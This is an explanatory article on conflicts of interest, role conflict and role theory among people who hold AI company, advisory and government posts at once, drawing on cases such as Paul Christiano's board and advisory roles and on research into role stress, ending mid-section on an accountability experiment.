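# Conflicts of interest among people who hold AI company, advisory and government roles at the same time

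## The people, the posts and the basic terms

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private or second interest could improperly influence a judgement that someone owes to others. Rules against such conflicts date back at least to the seventeenth century, when Jean-Baptiste Colbert, a minister of Louis XIV, barred clergy and members of parliament from any activity in the jurisdictions over France's waters and forests, according to *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions*. In artificial intelligence, conflicts can arise because many of the people who advise governments on the technology also work for, advise or own part of a company that builds it. A person has a dual role if they hold two or more posts at the same time, at least one of them public. The term "revolving door" refers to people moving between public office and industry, in either direction, and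 leaving one job before starting the next.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. He was also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small office in the US Department of Commerce that evaluates advanced AI models. Christiano specializes in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and led that research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The foundation named both his board and government posts in its announcement, and added in a footnote that in his government work he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and all evaluations of models. Christiano told a questioner that he holds no OpenAI shares, in a reply under *Personal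 statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the copy of his own announcement on the forum LessWrong.

Holding both posts can be awkward even if nobody has done anything wrong. The committee needs someone who will learn a great deal about OpenAI's models and help the company manage their risks, while the government office needs advice that is independent of any developer.

### Primary and secondary interests

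The standard way of describing conflicts of interest comes from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), a medical journal article by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. A primary interest is what a professional's post obliges them to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is anything else that might sway the professional, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary interest.

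An Institute of Medicine committee adopted this definition in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, but changed the wording slightly to say that the circumstances create a *risk* of undue influence. The change makes explicit that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anybody. Under the definition, a secondary interest, such as wanting to earn money or win promotion, is objectionable only when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision.

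The primary interest in a public post is broad. The Governance Institute of Australia (2023) defines public duty to include serving the public interest, the agency and the public ethically, as well as carrying out assigned tasks and following policy. An adviser can therefore complete every piece of work on time and still fail in that duty.

The term "conflict of interest" describes a person's situation and does not judge their character. People accused of a conflict often answer that they would never let money affect them, or ask critics to look at their decisions. The Institute of Medicine committee replied that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. It added that most people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality, and the few who can may discover a bad decision only after it has done damage. Archon Fung and Thompson add,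 in the Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, that officials may deceive themselves about their own motives.

The National Academies chapter grades the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion over decisions. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decisions affect, and whether anyone independent reviews them.

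The test gives a mixed result for Christiano. He holds no shares, so he lacks the most obvious financial stake. But he still has a board seat, which the chapter lists as an example of a close and lasting tie. His recusal sharply limits his discretion, but its scope is hard to define, because a testing standard for the whole industry would affect OpenAI without naming it.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

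Most written policies distinguish between actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest. *Policies on doctors' declaration of interests in medical organisations* compared 31 policies and found that 29 covered all three. A conflict is actual if the interests clash now, potential if they may clash later, and perceived if an observer could reasonably suspect a clash, whether or not there is one.

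A government adviser who owns shares in an AI developer has an actual conflict of interest when the ministry asks for advice on a contract with that developer. The conflict is potential while the contract is only an idea. It is perceived if the adviser sold the shares last month and told nobody, because a well-informed outsider would still suspect a conflict. According to the science minister, McDonald (2026), British officials looked for "actual or perceived" conflicts in August 2026, when Matt Clifford, then chair of the public research funder ARIA, was about to join Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

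The 2009 committee objected to this vocabulary, with good reason. Contrasting "perceived" with "actual" suggests that a conflict becomes real only when someone has favoured the secondary interest. By then the problem has usually become something worse, such as misconduct or a kickback. A loose notion of appearances also lets people treat uninformed suspicion as a charge. It is safer to use "perceived" for what a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would suspect, and "actual" to mean that a decision is at hand, without implying that anyone has decided it badly.

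### Commitment and role conflict

Two other problems often accompany conflicts of interest. A conflict of commitment arises when outside work, even respectable work, takes time, attention or loyalty that a person owes to their main post. Role conflict arises when the expectations attached to a person's posts cannot all be met, regardless of who holds the posts or what that person owns.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company works one day a week for a government testing office. She owns shares in her employer, and the office asks her to grade the company's new model. Everyone agrees on what she should do and she has ample time to do it, so she has only a conflict of interest. Now suppose she has sold the shares and left the company but kept the testing work, and she spends part of her testing day volunteering for a charity. The charity has no stake in AI and has not asked for those hours, so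 she has only a conflict of commitment. Finally, suppose she stops volunteering. The minister instructs her to publish the test results by Friday, and the security service instructs her to withhold them. She has no private stake and plenty of time, but she cannot obey both instructions, so she has only a role conflict. The Institute of Medicine committee would call this a conflict of obligation, because both duties have a fair claim to be primary.

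A role conflict can therefore arise between two public posts, with no company involved. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung became both vice-chair of Britain's AI testing body and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026. The duties of these posts could in principle conflict.

A conflict of interest doesn't require shares either. Under Christiano's announcement on LessWrong, one commenter held that he had softened his tone because he was now a director. Another found the text stark compared with his earlier writing and thought the two effects might work in opposite directions. Neither could know his motives, but they were arguing about a real conflict. A company expects some discretion from its directors, while readers had come to value Christiano for saying what he thought.

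Some writers would treat all this as one idea. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* draws on a definition by Komesaroff and colleagues under which a conflict of interest arises whenever two coexisting interests are incompatible in a decision. That definition is simpler, but it puts the engineer caught between minister and security service in the same class as the engineer grading her own employer, even though selling shares helps only in the second case.

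### Interests other than money

Rules concentrate on money because, in the Institute of Medicine committee's view, financial gain is easier to count than other motives and so easier to regulate fairly, though it is no more corrupting. The committee also listed professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests. At least four more deserve attention in AI policy.

The most obvious non-financial interest is an employer's reputation. People who own no shares may still not want their company to look reckless, because their colleagues work there and their own reputation is tied to it. A research agenda can also be an interest, since a scientist who has spent ten years on one method of making AI safe has a reason to think that governments should fund it.

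Funders are harder to see from outside. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges that a United Nations panel on AI has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed, and reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the roles of Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's best-known scientists. Bengio chaired an AI safety report commissioned by the British government, sits on the advisory board of a funding programme and leads a project that the programme funds. Kahl also notes that in 2025 the government planned to award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the institute Bengio founded, partly because he chaired the report. Kahl accepts that governments are right to seek out distinguished experts and that each role may be properly governed, but objects that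 nobody has been seen to check how the roles fit together.

Convictions about AI risk can also bend judgement, which raises the question of whether they count as secondary interests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. A tester who thinks the public needs a warning may read an ambiguous result as alarming, while one who thinks the danger is overblown may dismiss it. But governments hire experts partly for their considered views of the risks, and nobody can sell a belief or hand it to a trustee. If every opinion counted as a secondary interest,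 every competent person would have a conflict. Thompson's scheme offers a workable test, which is whether the conviction competes with the duty of the post, for instance when the post requires a neutral account of the evidence.

### What the posts demand

"Adviser" may mean someone who explains government to a company or someone who explains technology to a government. OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, in November 2026 to advise its leaders and help its teams understand what national security institutions need. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, advises Anthropic and Microsoft. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reports that he may not lobby the government for Anthropic and has said he will give his earnings to charity. On the public side, *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison,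 2026) describes a British panel with members from industry, universities, civil society and the public sector. They challenge and advise officials on the officials' own use of AI.

| Post | What it demands | What else may weigh with the holder |
|---|---|---|
| **Company side** | | |
| Safety researcher | Find dangers in the employer's models and report them; keep its technical secrets | Shares, publications, standing among colleagues |
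| Executive | Advance the business and speak for it | Shares, bonus, the company's reputation |
| Board member or trustee | Oversee management; in a nonprofit, protect its mission | Fees, loyalty to fellow directors |
| Paid adviser | Supply knowledge the company lacks, often of government | Fees and the hope of renewal |
| Investor | Raise the value of a holding, often with other people's money | Good relations with founders |
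| **Public side** | | |
| Full-time official | Serve the public interest and the agency | A future employer, a policy the official designed |
| Part-time adviser | Give impartial advice on a limited number of days | A main employer, clients, investments |
| Committee member | Give independent judgement or, as a representative member, speak for an outside group | An employer, a funder, a research field |
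| Chair of a public body | Lead the body and guard its money and good name | Other posts, ties to firms in the same sector |
| Reserve officer | Obey orders on duty and lend civilian skills | A civilian employer that may sell to the armed forces |

Some people belong in two or more rows of this table. The US Army's Detachment 201 commissioned technology executives as reserve officers, and people from companies have also sat on the US president's science council.

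### Why AI produces so many dual roles

Most people who know how to build and test the most capable models learned it inside a handful of companies, so governments that want that knowledge recruit those companies' current or former staff. The companies also want people who know government. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* argues that such hires give companies more than access to ministers, because the rules for AI are still being written and a former cabinet minister can tell a company how a government is likely to react. Most of the cases it cites are revolving-door moves, in which people leave one sector for the other. But when both sides want the same few people, an obvious solution is for those people to hold roles in both at once.

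Pay can also create conflicts of interest, because technology companies pay senior staff partly in shares, which, unlike a salary, do not end with the job. City AM reported that Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, built up shares worth more than $19 million in six years at Meta. The National Academies chapter singles out equity in small biotechnology firms because its value can depend on a single clinical trial. The value of shares in an AI developer may similarly depend on a safety finding or a large public contract. Investors who take government roles have the same exposure. They include David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and Ian Hogarth, who came to chair Britain's AI safety body.

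Company, advisory and government roles overlap at the public bodies that test AI models. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, studied the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024. Safety evaluations were central to their work, and none of the institutes had regulatory powers. An institute that cannot compel a company to hand over a model has to rely on the company's goodwill, and it needs staff who can understand what they receive. The American institute then had about a dozen staff and $10 million. Araujo and colleagues report that closeness to industry had been productive and that some analysts feared for the institutes' impartiality. Both observations seem right, because the closeness that helps an institute do its work can also bias it.

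The American body has since grown weaker. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre, now under its third name, still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader, so the head of its parent institute was also its acting director, and it had stopped publishing its research. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may well be sincere, and the centre plainly needs the money, but a testing body has some reason to stay on good terms with a company that argues for its budget. The centre also faces pressure from government. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre could mute its findings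 in deference to industry, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps funds. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### The case for and the case against

The best argument for appointing people with company ties is that a government that excludes them could end up judging frontier models with staff who have never worked on one, and its mistakes would affect everyone who uses the technology. Don Fox, a former acting head of the US Office of Government Ethics, told Vox that temporary appointments attract talent "that you might not otherwise get". Medicine has accepted a similar argument for some clinical trials. The National Academies chapter would let a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery help design its first trial if the trial would not be safe without that scientist. It treats such cases as exceptions and requires safeguards.

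In 2023 Linda Lourie, a lawyer, joined a Pentagon office that steers private capital towards military technology while keeping her job at WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that serves technology and defence companies. She said she expected no conflicts and would be very careful to avoid them. The Pentagon said appointees like her took part only in broad policy discussions. Kathleen Clark, a law professor, objected that this kind of appointment lacks the open meetings and other safeguards of a federal advisory board. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, told Vox that no human brain has the "Herculean firewalls" needed to forget a continuing employer.

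Recusal addresses part of this problem, but the government loses some of the expertise it wanted from the person recused. Christiano must stay out of all model evaluations, which Araujo and colleagues found to be central to the work of institutes like his. If the government narrows the recusal to get that expertise back, it needs someone else to review the expert's work. Under the National Academies chapter, such reviewers must be independent and have no conflicts of their own, but in this field they would have to come from the same small pool of people.

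## How incompatible expectations reach one person

When someone recuses themselves from a decision, their manager still hopes for loyalty and an official still hopes for frank advice. Sociologists and psychologists use role theory to study how such expectations reach people and conflict. In this theory, a role is the behaviour that others expect from whoever holds a position. The theory helps explain how someone who owns no shares and intends to behave well can still fail to meet other people's fair expectations.

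In 1957, the American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the idea of the role-set, the many kinds of relationships that come with a single position. A schoolteacher deals with pupils, parents, other teachers, a head and a school board, and they disagree about what a good teacher does, partly because they occupy different positions themselves. So a person can face contradictory expectations with only one job. Merton treated holding several positions as a separate complication. Someone with a dual role has both problems, because each post has its own role-set.

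### An invented case

Suppose a researcher works on safety at a company that develops AI models. She also sits on a government committee drafting a rule on which AI incidents developers must report. The government appointed her as an independent member, and she owns shares in her employer.

The committee is considering two drafts. The broad draft would require a report whenever a model gets into a computer system without permission, even if no harm follows. The narrow draft would require a report only after serious damage. The researcher has seen her company's incident log and is the only committee member who knows that the company would have filed 40 reports last year under the broad draft and two under the narrow one.

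### The role episode

In *Organizational Stress* (1964), a study of American working life, the psychologist Robert Kahn and colleagues described how expectations reach a person. They called one round of this process a role episode. Olsson's *The Relationship Between Role Conflict and Ambiguity and Types of Communication* (1986) explains the model in detail and also draws on Kahn's later papers.

An episode begins when role senders, the people who communicate expectations to the holder of a post, form a view of what the holder should do. In the invented case, the company's policy director sees that the broad draft would put 40 incidents on record and decides that the researcher should argue for the narrow one. Kahn and colleagues thought that the organisation's size, ranks and finances affect what senders expect and how hard they press, as do the personalities of the people involved, how far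 they trust each other and who depends on whom. A director with a say in the researcher's promotion can press harder than a committee chair who sees her once a month.

The senders then communicate their expectations, sometimes indirectly. The evening before the committee meets, the director emails the researcher a page of arguments for the narrow draft and adds that he hopes it helps.

The researcher has to work out what the director wants, and she may get it wrong. Olsson describes work by Kraut (1966), who gave the name "distortion conflict" to the gap between what a sender expects and what the holder of the post believes the sender expects. If the director meant his page as background and she takes it for an order, she faces a conflict that one phone call could resolve. If she instead mistakes an order for background, she will feel no conflict until he hears how the meeting went.

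People in this position may comply, try to persuade the people making the demands to change them, or avoid the problem by convincing themselves it doesn't exist. The researcher partly complies by reading out the director's arguments, but she says whose they are and offers no opinion of her own.

Her response affects what the senders do next. Kahn and his co-author French held that partial compliance may lead senders to increase the pressure, while visible anxiety may lead them to ease off. The director, half satisfied, asks to see her remarks in advance next time. The chair, who has heard the company's opinion but not the researcher's, asks for hers in writing. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but her compromise, which looked prudent, gave each side a reason to ask for more, and a second episode has begun with both demands sharper than in the first.

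### Which demands really clash

Kahn and colleagues defined role conflict as two or more sets of pressures such that complying with one makes it harder to comply with another. A stricter definition requires that the expectations cannot all be met. The looser definition may be one reason role conflict looked so common in their national survey, where nearly half of respondents faced some form of it.

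They sorted role conflict by where the pressures come from:

- **Conflict within one sender** arises when the same person makes incompatible demands. Their example was a supervisor who asks for material that a subordinate can't get through normal channels, and who also forbids going around those channels.
- **Conflict between senders** arises when different people pull in different directions. Senior managers may want a supervisor to watch staff more closely while the staff want to be left alone.
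- **Conflict between roles** arises when membership of one group interferes with membership of another. Kahn and colleagues had work and family in mind, but a company and a government committee fit the definition equally well.
- **Conflict between person and role** arises when a post requires something that its holder thinks wrong, such as joining a price-fixing conspiracy.

Role overload often accompanies these conflicts. It occurs when every demand is legitimate but nobody could meet them all in the time available. Kahn and colleagues classed it as a form of conflict between senders, and Olsson notes that it forces people to set priorities.

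The researcher in the invented case meets all of these, though some of her difficulties are less serious than they look.

| The demands | Kind of conflict | Do they really clash? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy director wants her to argue for the narrow draft; the chair wants her own judgement | Between roles | Yes, because she cannot promise both |
| The company's lawyer wants the incident log kept secret; the chair wants to know how often incidents happen | Between roles | Yes, unless the company agrees to release the figures |
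| The policy director wants the narrow draft; her colleagues in safety want the broad one, so that companies learn from each other's near misses | Between senders | Yes, but the chief executive could settle it |
| The chair wants evidence from inside the industry; the chair also wants nothing that the committee cannot publish | Within one sender | Yes, for anything the company keeps secret |
| The policy director wants the narrow draft; she believes that harmless break-ins give the best warning of harmful ones | Between person and role | Yes |
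| Officials want few enough reports for a small team to read; her colleagues in safety want harmless incidents reported | Between roles | No, if a one-line form will do for harmless incidents |
| Her manager wants a model test finished on Thursday; the committee meets on Thursday | Overload | No, if the manager will accept the test on Friday |

The conflict between the policy director's and the chair's expectations is the hardest to resolve. The director wants the researcher to argue for the narrow draft whatever she thinks of it, while the chair wants her own opinion, even if it goes against the company. If she had studied both drafts and preferred the narrow one, she could satisfy both people by saying so, but their demands would still be incompatible. The conflict would disappear if the government had appointed her as a representative member, because the chair would then expect to hear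 the company's position.

Conflicting expectations are harder to settle when they come from two roles than when they come from people within one organisation. When the policy director and the safety team disagree, they have a common superior who can tell the researcher which of them to follow. No one has authority over both the company and the committee, so she has to work out the priorities herself or persuade the two organisations to negotiate what each expects of her.

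Her shares are not in the table because owning them doesn't lead anyone to expect anything of her. They give her a separate conflict of interest, since 40 public reports might well lower the share price, but selling the shares would not change any of the expectations in the table.

### When nobody knows what to expect

Role ambiguity is a lack of clear information about what a post requires. The information may be missing, open to more than one reading, or clear but quick to change. Olsson reports that over 30% of the people in the national survey experienced role ambiguity and over 60% wanted their organisation to do something about it. Kahn and Quinn found that people can be unsure how well they must perform, what they are responsible for, what personal style others want from them, and what the organisation's norms are.

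The word "independent" in the researcher's letter of appointment is ambiguous. It could mean that she must not discuss the drafts with anyone at the company, or only that she must not take orders from anyone there. Her director assumes that she can discuss them, the chair assumes that she can't, and neither has asked the other.

Clearing up an ambiguity can expose a conflict. Suppose a researcher at an AI company sits on an advisory committee, and her appointment letter doesn't say whether the committee's drafts are confidential. She can discuss the committee's work with her director at the company and feel that she is serving both sides. Once the committee's chair states in writing that the drafts are confidential, she knows she has to disappoint either the chair or her director. She may be more uncomfortable, but a conflict she knows about is easier to manage than one she discovers after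 a leak.

### Measuring the conflict

In 1970 Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published the questionnaire that made role conflict a standard topic of workplace research. They analysed managers' answers and found that role conflict and role ambiguity were separate factors, so a person could score high on one and low on the other. The questionnaire has 14 items, eight on conflict and six on ambiguity, according to QIC-WD's research summary *Role Stress*. People rate how well each statement describes their work, for instance whether they receive incompatible requests from two or more people.

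*A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) reports that about 85% of later studies used these scales. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) describes an analysis by Tracy and Johnson, who found that people's answers depended more on whether a statement sounded stressful or comfortable than on whether it concerned conflict or ambiguity. If they are right, the questionnaire partly measures how unhappy people are at work, which would inflate its correlations with other signs of unhappiness.

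The four kinds of conflict have also proved hard to separate in people's answers. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* reports an attempt to write a scale for all four. Experts cut an initial 224 statements to 96, which were then tested on 65 people. Forty-three statements were kept, and the answers fell into three groups rather than four. A second study of 100 people confirmed this result. The four categories are still useful for thinking through a case like the researcher's, but they are less reliable as a description of what people feel.

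Rizzo and colleagues designed their questionnaire for people who work in an organisation. A person with both a company job and a committee seat would have to decide which post to answer for, and might report little conflict within either post even if the two conflict with each other.

### Strain without much loss of performance

Jackson and Schuler collected some 200 articles and pooled the correlations from the 96 that reported enough detail. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things do not vary together in a straight line. For each pair of variables, they averaged the correlations, weighting each by its study's number of participants. They then adjusted the averages away from 0, because imprecise questionnaires and samples of similar people both make correlations look weaker than they are. The table gives the uncorrected average first and the corrected one in brackets.

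| What researchers compared | Role conflict | Role ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Tension or anxiety | 0.28 (0.43) | 0.30 (0.47) |
| General job satisfaction | −0.31 (−0.48) | −0.30 (−0.46) |
| Inclination to leave the job | 0.21 (0.34) | 0.18 (0.29) |
| Performance, as others rate it | −0.07 (−0.11) | −0.08 (−0.12) |
| Performance, as people rate their own | −0.02 (−0.03) | −0.24 (−0.37) |
| Performance on objective measures | 0.01 (0.02) | −0.08 (−0.10) |

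People who report more role conflict are clearly tenser, less satisfied and more inclined to leave, but their performance is barely different. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even on the corrected figures role conflict shares about 18% of its variation with tension and about 1% with other people's ratings of performance. The corrected figures call for some caution, because most of the rise in the correlation with tension, from 0.28 to 0.43, comes from an estimate of how much less varied the typical sample was than working life in general. Correcting only for imprecise questionnaires would raise it to about 0.31.

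Later reviews with more data also found only a weak link between role conflict and performance. Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, found a correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and performance and a negligible −0.07 for conflict, whatever the type of job and whoever did the rating. Gilboa and colleagues pooled 169 samples with 35,265 employees and found a correlation of −0.24 between ambiguity and overall performance. For conflict, the correlations with overall performance, self-ratings and supervisors' ratings were between −0.08 and −0.12. The correlation was stronger, at −0.16, in the few studies that measured the quality of the work, which is the aspect that matters most in an adviser.

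To explain why conflict does less damage than ambiguity, Gilboa and colleagues suggest that people who face conflicting demands can negotiate priorities and deadlines with the people making them, whereas someone who doesn't know what others want has nothing to negotiate about. *Role conflict and performance*, which concerns sports teams, hypothesizes that contradictory instructions hurt performance by leaving players unsure what their role is.

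Seniority may make matters worse, even though senior people have more power to refuse. Gilboa and colleagues found that overload was more strongly associated with poorer overall performance among managers (−0.14) than among other staff (−0.07). Conflict was also more strongly associated with lower ratings of one's own work among managers (−0.15 against −0.07). Only four of their nine comparisons between the two groups showed a significant difference, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The pattern matters for AI policy because governments mostly appoint senior people to advise them.

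Dual roles could harm decisions in ways these reviews would miss, because a supervisor's rating is the opinion of only one role sender. If the researcher gave in to her policy director on every point, her company might rate her work as excellent, and a study that relied on that rating would record high conflict and high performance. The harm would be in the committee's rule, which her company's appraisal doesn't cover. To detect it, someone would have to ask the chair as well, or judge the rule itself.

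The correlations also don't establish what causes what, because almost all the studies Jackson and Schuler reviewed surveyed people only once. Conflicting demands may make people anxious, but anxious people may also notice more conflict in the same job. Jackson's 1983 field experiment, a rare exception, gave hospital nursing staff a larger part in decisions. The change was only weakly related to conflict and ambiguity after three months, but moderately related after six. This suggests that people with a say in their work can get others to adjust their expectations, though slowly.

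### Written rules and professional norms

Written rules can clarify what the committee expects of the researcher, but her employer may still expect something else. Jackson and Schuler found that written rules and procedures were associated with much less ambiguity about expectations (a corrected correlation of −0.49) but hardly less conflict between them (−0.11).

Written rules may even increase conflict for people with strong professional norms. Jackson and Schuler cite Organ and Greene (1981), who found this among professionals, and explain that an organisation's rules often encourage different behaviour from a profession's norms. For example, a confidentiality rule that seems routine to a company lawyer may seem to a safety researcher like a duty to hide a danger. Jackson and Schuler advised writing rules that agree with professional norms where such norms exist.

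How leaders treat their staff also seems to matter. Staff had less role conflict when their leaders showed concern for them (−0.42). The link was weaker for leaders who concentrated on assigning tasks and setting out expectations (−0.27). Jackson and Schuler's explanation is that a considerate leader gives people a chance to raise contradictions and resolve them, while a leader who only announces expectations may not. A chair will probably learn more by asking the researcher what her employer wants from her than by sending her a code of conduct.

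### Strain or advantage?

So far, holding several posts has looked like a burden. This was the usual view among sociologists after William Goode introduced the term "role strain" in 1960 for the difficulty of meeting the demands of one's roles. Goode thought strain was a normal part of social life, because everyone has more obligations than they can fully meet and has to ration time and effort among them. On this view, a third post adds to the strain.

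Sam Sieber disputed this in 1974, arguing that the benefits of accumulating roles tend to outweigh the stress. He complained that theorists had counted the duties attached to roles while neglecting the rights. He listed four kinds of reward. Each role brings privileges, such as the researcher's access to officials. Holding several roles makes a person's standing more secure, because failure in one leaves the others intact. It also supplies resources, including contacts and information, that help the person advance and do each job better. And it can enrich the personality and gratify the ego.

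The meta-analyses do not show whether Goode or Sieber is right, because they compare people by how much conflict they feel, not by how many roles they have. Both may well be right about the same person. The researcher could be tired and torn on Thursdays and still consider the committee seat the best part of her working life.

Sieber's argument bears on independence because someone who could earn a living elsewhere is freer to refuse a manager, and a respected public post may make it easier to find other work. A researcher with a secure university chair and a committee seat has this protection, but one whose shares will be worth a great deal if she stays another year has much less of it, however many posts she holds.

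But Sieber was weighing what roles do for the people who hold them, and a double position that benefits the researcher can still harm the committee that relies on her. Some of the rewards on his list, such as contacts, advancement and gratification, are what Thompson would call secondary interests. The more rewarding she finds the position, the more she has to lose by offending either the company or the government, and the more tempted she is to tell both what they want to hear.

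Very little research covers people who hold a company job, an advisory seat and a government post at the same time, and no interview study appears to have examined them. The nearest evidence concerns boundary spanning, which is work that connects different groups or organisations. Olsson describes a study by Miles (1976) in which people who did more of this work reported more role conflict, particularly between different people's expectations of them. Scientific research was instead associated with conflict between the person and the role. A safety researcher who advises a government does both kinds of work.

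## How people anticipate and answer competing expectations

Kahn and colleagues described how people respond to conflicting pressures. Six years earlier, the sociologist Neal Gross and his colleagues Ward Mason and Alexander McEachern had proposed a way to predict which response someone would choose. They presented it in *Explorations in Role Analysis* (1958), a study of American school superintendents, who run a district's schools and answer to its school board. They meant the theory to cover conflicts within a single job as well as between two positions.

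### A decision procedure

Suppose someone faces two expectations, A and B, and cannot fully meet both. Rinehart's *An Analysis of Selected Role Conflict Variables* (1961) explains that Gross and colleagues began with how that person sees the situation. An expectation is legitimate if the person feels that others have a right to hold it, and it carries sanctions if the person thinks they would react badly to a refusal. Each expectation may or may not be legitimate, and may or may not carry strong sanctions, which gives 16 possible situations. The person can conform to A, conform to B, compromise, or avoid both.

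The choice also depends on what the person cares about:

- **Moral** people go by legitimacy. They conform if only one expectation is legitimate, compromise if both are, and avoid both if neither is.
- **Expedient** people go by sanctions. They conform if only one expectation carries a penalty and compromise if both do. If neither does, they fall back on legitimacy.
- **Moral-expedient** people weigh the two together. In effect, each expectation scores one point for being legitimate and one for carrying sanctions. The higher score wins, a tie leads to compromise, and they avoid both expectations only if neither scores at all.

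In the invented case, the policy director at the researcher's company expects her to argue for the narrow draft of the incident rule (A). The committee's chair expects her to give her own judgement (B), and she privately prefers the broad draft. The government appointed her as an independent member, so she thinks only the chair's expectation is legitimate.

At first, the director has a say in her promotion, while the chair can neither remove her nor affect her career. Then the company takes the director out of her promotion decisions, and the government lets the chair remove members who argue their employer's case.

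| Her orientation | Only the director can penalise her | Only the chair can penalise her |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Gives her own view | Gives her own view |
| Expedient | Argues for the narrow draft | Gives her own view |
| Moral-expedient | Compromises, perhaps by proposing a yearly summary of harmless incidents | Gives her own view |

After the change, the government no longer needs to know what sort of person it has appointed. The company's change would have been enough by itself, because all three types would give their own view if nobody could penalise her. With only the government's change, both the director and the chair could have penalised her, and an expedient researcher would have compromised.

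What she considers legitimate matters as much as the penalties. Suppose her appointment letter is vague, and she thinks her employer also has a fair claim on her loyalty. If she is moral, she now compromises under both sets of sanctions, whereas if she is expedient, she gives her honest view once only the chair can penalise her. A conscientious adviser could therefore serve the committee worse than a cynical one. A sentence in the letter forbidding members to take instructions would solve this if she accepts it.

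### How often the predictions came true

Gross and colleagues asked superintendents what was expected of them by groups such as parents, local politicians, the press and their own families. Teachers and the school board might disagree about a pay rise, for example. The superintendents also said whether each expectation was legitimate, what would happen if they ignored it, and what they did.

Rinehart gives results for two simplified versions of the theory that leave out a person's orientation. Across four kinds of conflict, predictions based on sanctions alone were right in 87%, 79%, 75% and 87% of cases, and those based on legitimacy alone were right in 84%, 27%, 65% and 66%. Using both together did no better than using sanctions alone.

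These figures are high for a prediction about human behaviour, but the superintendents supplied both the inputs and the outcome. A superintendent who has just told an interviewer that the school board would be furious has a reason to remember giving in to it. The figures would also be easier to interpret alongside a simple benchmark, such as how often always guessing the most common response would be correct.

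Other researchers had less success. Rinehart reports that Howard Ehrlich tried to predict how state police troopers would resolve five conflicts. Predictions based on legitimacy were right in between 0% and 72% of cases, depending on the conflict, and predictions based on how strongly others insisted on their expectation did about as well. Delbert Miller and Fremont Shull used both legitimacy and sanctions, and correctly predicted 71% of responses in seven samples of business and labour leaders.

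Rinehart's own study covered 58 police recruits in their first week of training. Legitimacy and sanctions were both weakly associated with what the recruits expected to do, and the association was not clearly stronger for sanctions. The study was a poor test of the theory because the recruits were guessing about a job they hadn't started, and Rinehart included those who faced no conflict.

Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. Rinehart describes a police post whose commander made troopers wash their cars after every patrol, even if the cars were clean. Gross and colleagues would have asked the troopers whether the commander had a right to expect this. Miller and Shull would have asked whether it was right and reasonable, and Ehrlich whether the troopers were accountable to the commander. A trooper could easily answer yes to the first and third questions and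 no to the second. The researcher might similarly accept her director's authority and still think this request improper.

It can be just as hard for people to tell what sanctions they would face. Ehrlich had to drop a question asking troopers what others would do if they disobeyed, because the troopers could not answer it coherently. An adviser may also be unsure whether a disappointed director would block her promotion. If she assumes he would, she will behave as though he had threatened her.

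The original theory also handles only two expectations at a time, while the researcher faces at least half a dozen. *A generalization of the role expectation conflict theory with a methodological analysis* extends it to any number and proves that the extended version is logically consistent. The proof does not show whether people actually choose this way.

### Adjusting before anyone asks

In their procedure, Gross and colleagues treat the person's own opinion as settled. But people may adjust an opinion while they are still forming it, because they know who will hear it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this with 325 people.

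The participants considered four controversial issues in American politics: affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. The experimenters told some participants that their answers would be anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose politics the experimenters described as liberal or conservative or did not describe. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before rating each policy, and the other half rated the policies first.

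The table gives the average results. Views and complexity are both scored from 1 to 7, and a higher score for views means they are more liberal. A complexity score of 1 means someone considered only one side of an issue, and a score of 3 means they saw merit in both sides without working out how to weigh them.

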